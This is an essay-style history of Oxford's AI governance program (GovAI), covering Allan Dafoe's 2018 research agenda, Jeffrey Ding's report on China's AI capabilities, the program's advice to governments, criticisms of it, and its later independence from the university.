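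Dafoe issued version 1.0 of the agenda on 27 August 2018, although Sandberg dates its publication to 2017, the year of the first draft. By the end of 2018 the program had five full-time researchers and a new name, the Center for the Governance of AI. GovAI (2018) claimed more than ten research outputs for the year, including the expert survey, the policy desiderata and the report on malicious use. FHI's researchers had begun all three before the program existed.

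### Why a safe design might not be enough

Sandberg attributes the new program to FHI's growing conviction that solving the technical problem of AI safety "might not be enough", because someone would still have to persuade the people who build and use AI to adopt the solution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, similarly distinguishes AI safety, which is about how people build AI, from AI governance, which is about the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it.

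Developers might not use a technical solution to AI safety if it costs too much. Dafoe describes an optimistic view that developers could prevent catastrophes for 1–10% of what a system costs to develop, and a less optimistic view that safety would cost 10–100%. For a $1 billion system, that could mean perhaps $50 million or perhaps $500 million. Most companies would probably pay the smaller sum, but a company might refuse to pay the larger one if the delay or expense would let a rival overtake it.

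Dafoe argues that ordinary incentives may not take care of this, mainly because much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people in other countries or later generations, who are neither customers nor voters. People who expect those incentives to be enough point out that engineers don't want their bridges to fall down, and that customers, courts and regulators usually force an industry to improve after an accident. But people can learn from an accident only if they survive the first one in a position to do so.

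Dafoe has a better argument, which would hold even if making AI safe required no sacrifices. He lists four sources of catastrophe, and only one is AI that fails to share human values. The other three could happen without any AI malfunctioning. One is totalitarian rule, since a dictator with reliable, obedient AI could watch everyone and detect lies. Another is war between great powers, for instance because AI made a crisis escalate faster than leaders could follow. The last is a slower process in which competitors must keep giving up things they value to keep up with one another, and could end up with little of value left.

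Dafoe goes further and calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with all four risks. This seems too strong for misaligned AI, because no law or treaty can make a machine safe if nobody knows how. He could reply that good institutions would fund the missing research and hold back dangerous systems until it was done. But that assumes governments could enforce a long delay, and his program had yet to find out whether they could.

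### The research agenda

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to the tasks of building a new city.

| Cluster | Its counterpart in building a city | Some of Dafoe's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will powerful abilities arrive one after another or many at once? How does progress depend on computing power, data and talent? Could outsiders tell whether a system is safe? |
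| AI politics | The conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses | Will AI make totalitarian governments stronger and more durable? When would a state take control of AI research or close it to outsiders? What could start an international race, and how could countries escape one? |
| AI ideal governance | The master plan | What would countries build together if they could cooperate? Which values should global institutions serve? How could they reassure powerful groups? |

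The first question is important because a sudden advance would leave governments little time to react. Dafoe suggests one way this could happen, using a formula where progress equals the lowest of several inputs. Suppose these are algorithms, data and computing power, with levels of 2, 8 and 8. Progress is then 2, and doubling the computing power changes nothing. If much better algorithms then raise that input to 8, progress jumps from 2 to 8, because data and computing power are already high enough. Judging the danger by what AI could do just before the jump would badly underestimate it.

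Another technical question is whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote a paper in 2018 on how the balance between them changes as both invest more. A simplified case of breaking into software shows why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a program has ten flaws, attackers and defenders each have the same independent probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and an attack succeeds if the attackers find at least one flaw that the defenders missed. The probability of success is

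1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

If both sides make little effort and *p* is 0.1, the attack succeeds 61% of the time. The success rate rises to 94% when *p* is 0.5, but falls to 9% when *p* is 0.99, because by then the defenders have repaired almost everything. An AI tool that improved both sides equally could therefore make computers less secure for some years and more secure after that. A government that banned the tool during the early years might prevent the later improvement.

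The politics cluster covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Its questions include how countries will respond if AI causes great inequality or unemployment, and whether their response will help or hinder international cooperation. Dafoe also asks how much it matters to the world whether the leader in AI is far ahead, which country it is in, and whether, for example, scientists govern it.

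Ideal governance is the least developed part of the agenda, with four pages compared with fourteen on politics and nineteen on the technical landscape. Dafoe still sees a practical reason to work on it early, because governments and companies may more readily accept a principle, such as sharing the benefits of AI, while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will win. A credible long-term plan could also encourage powerful countries to cooperate now, if it showed that their interests would be safe later.

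### Jeffrey Ding's report on China

Many of Dafoe's political questions depended on facts about China, and much of the evidence was in Chinese. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March, Ding (2018) used figures on the AI industries of several countries, his own translations of policy documents, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions.

China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued a national AI plan in July 2017 that called for a core AI industry with an annual output of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. Ding set out to correct four common beliefs about China's ambitions.

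Ding found that Chinese local governments and companies had begun planning for AI before this document. Tianjin, for instance, announced a $5 billion fund a month before the plan came out. Ministries, private companies, universities and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, so Beijing did not direct everything.

Ding also tested the common belief that China was winning an AI arms race. He built an index from four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI industry. For each driver he looked for figures showing a country's share of the world total, then combined the shares into a score from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was behind on every driver except data.

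Someone could object that data matters most, so Ding calculated how much more it would have to matter. Suppose China leads by 20 points on data, trails by 28 on each of the other drivers, and all four count equally. (These figures are invented, but they reproduce his result.) The average difference is

(20 − 28 − 28 − 28) ÷ 4 = −16

which is the gap between 33 and 17. To close it, data would have to count 84 ÷ 20 = 4.2 times as much as each of the others. Ding's own finding was that it would have to count more than four times as much.

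The last belief was that nobody in China discussed the ethics and safety of AI. Ding translated parts of a new book in which the research institute of Tencent, a large technology company, called for "strong regulations". Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls, so Ding had evidence of a debate but not of an agreed policy.

The index was the weakest part of the report, and Ding presented it as a first estimate, limited by the figures he could find for both countries. Journalists were less careful. An Axios headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), made the index sound like a measure of quality, but a country's share of the world's chips or AI companies doesn't measure how good its best system is. Ding had partly invited this reading by writing that China's capabilities were "about half" of America's.

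The report was still useful to people worried about a race. He told Axios that "some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown". American officials who wrongly believed that China was about to overtake them would have a reason to take risks. He, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner also warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss.

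Some parts of his comparison have held up better than others. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's AI Index, puts the American lead on a popular ranking of models at just 2.7% in March 2026. It also reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, although Chinese state funds make the comparison difficult. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, limited access to advanced chips remains a weakness for China, much as Ding found for hardware in 2018. China has nearly matched the best American models with a far smaller share of chips and money, which suggests that an index of inputs is a poor guide to the gap between the best systems.

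Ding's later essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* shifted attention from inventing AI to spreading it through the economy. It argued that China was weak at the latter, citing the country's limited adoption of earlier information technology. MERICS finds that Chinese adoption of language models is high, which counts against this argument, though trying out a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around AI.

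### Advice to governments

FHI was already advising officials before the program existed. In 2016, Cotton-Barratt spoke to a House of Commons committee. The committee cited an FHI project when it called for a standing commission on AI, which it wanted to be based at the Alan Turing Institute.

FHI reported that the government intended to create this commission. In the November 2017 budget, ministers instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government from inside a ministry and dealt with many of the same questions. FHI can fairly claim to have contributed to the committee's recommendation of a commission. Its part in the government's later decision is much less clear, because many other people were also calling for a body of this kind.

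In Brussels, Brundage met officials at the European Commission, and FHI's Niel Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. FHI also answered a White House request for information on the future of AI. In its October 2016 report, the White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence, which were central to FHI's work, should have "little impact on current policy".

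Contacts with governments increased after Dafoe arrived. He and Brundage wrote FHI's submission to a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017, and Dafoe spoke at a European Parliament subcommittee hearing on security and defence in 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI listed the German foreign office and the US Congress among those involved in events where its researchers had spoken. Such lists show that officials were willing to listen, but they rarely include what the officials did afterwards.

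### Criticisms of the program

A critic could say that GovAI neglected people whom AI was already harming. FHI announced that the program would follow current uses of AI in areas such as justice and the economy but would "primarily focus" on future systems. Dafoe's agenda is openly about extreme risks, and he wrote it for readers, many of them in the effective altruism movement, who already prioritized those risks.

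His defence is that markets are less likely to deal with extreme risks, and that people need more time to prepare for them. The systems he had in mind might also arrive soon. Drawing on the expert survey, he gave about a 10% chance that AI would radically change wealth or power within ten years. Most people would insure a house against a smaller chance of fire. These reasons justify having a program like GovAI, but they don't show how much of the money and talent in AI policy should go to such work.

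The focus on great powers is harder to justify on grounds of neglect, since foreign ministries and universities already study them. About half of the politics section is on international security, and GovAI's affiliates in 2018 came from the United States and Europe. A government in Africa or South America would find little in the agenda about regulating AI built by foreign companies. Dafoe could answer that a war or a reckless race between great powers would harm those countries too, and that only the great powers could prevent it. Still, people outside the great powers might ask different questions if they wrote the agenda.

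Some critics may worry more about GovAI's ties to AI companies. In his acknowledgements, Dafoe gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike of DeepMind. GovAI's researchers joined working groups at the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, and Bostrom attended a weekend on AGI that OpenAI's Sam Altman hosted. Brundage left for OpenAI in 2018, and Dafoe later joined DeepMind. Researchers who hope to work for a company may hesitate to recommend rules it would oppose, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

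GovAI's researchers could point out that they needed to know how companies make decisions, and that much of this information is not public. The funders GovAI named in 2018 were Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI, none of which sells AI. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its director had joined OpenAI's board. These connections don't prove that anyone softened a conclusion, but readers have good reason to want to know about them, and governments have good reason to seek advice from people without such ties as well.

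The program was also slow to produce recommendations that a minister could use. Dafoe wrote that leaders were already asking for guidance, but he deliberately declined to say which research should come first. He advised researchers to choose important, tractable and neglected questions, or to start with whatever most interested them. That may be good advice for scholars in a new field, who need to find out what they can do well, but it is little help to officials drafting legislation.

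In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". A fuller proposal came in 2023, when GovAI's Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors set out how governments could regulate the most capable AI models, with safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement powers. Critics had said this kind of advice was missing. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gives some support to the worry about companies.

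### The separation from Oxford

GovAI grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020. This is FHI's account, and the faculty might give a different one. FHI lost many of its researchers, but the move probably saved their project, because the faculty declined to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff and the institute closed in 2024. GovAI is now the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation that researches AI policy, advises decision-makers and offers fellowships to people entering the field.
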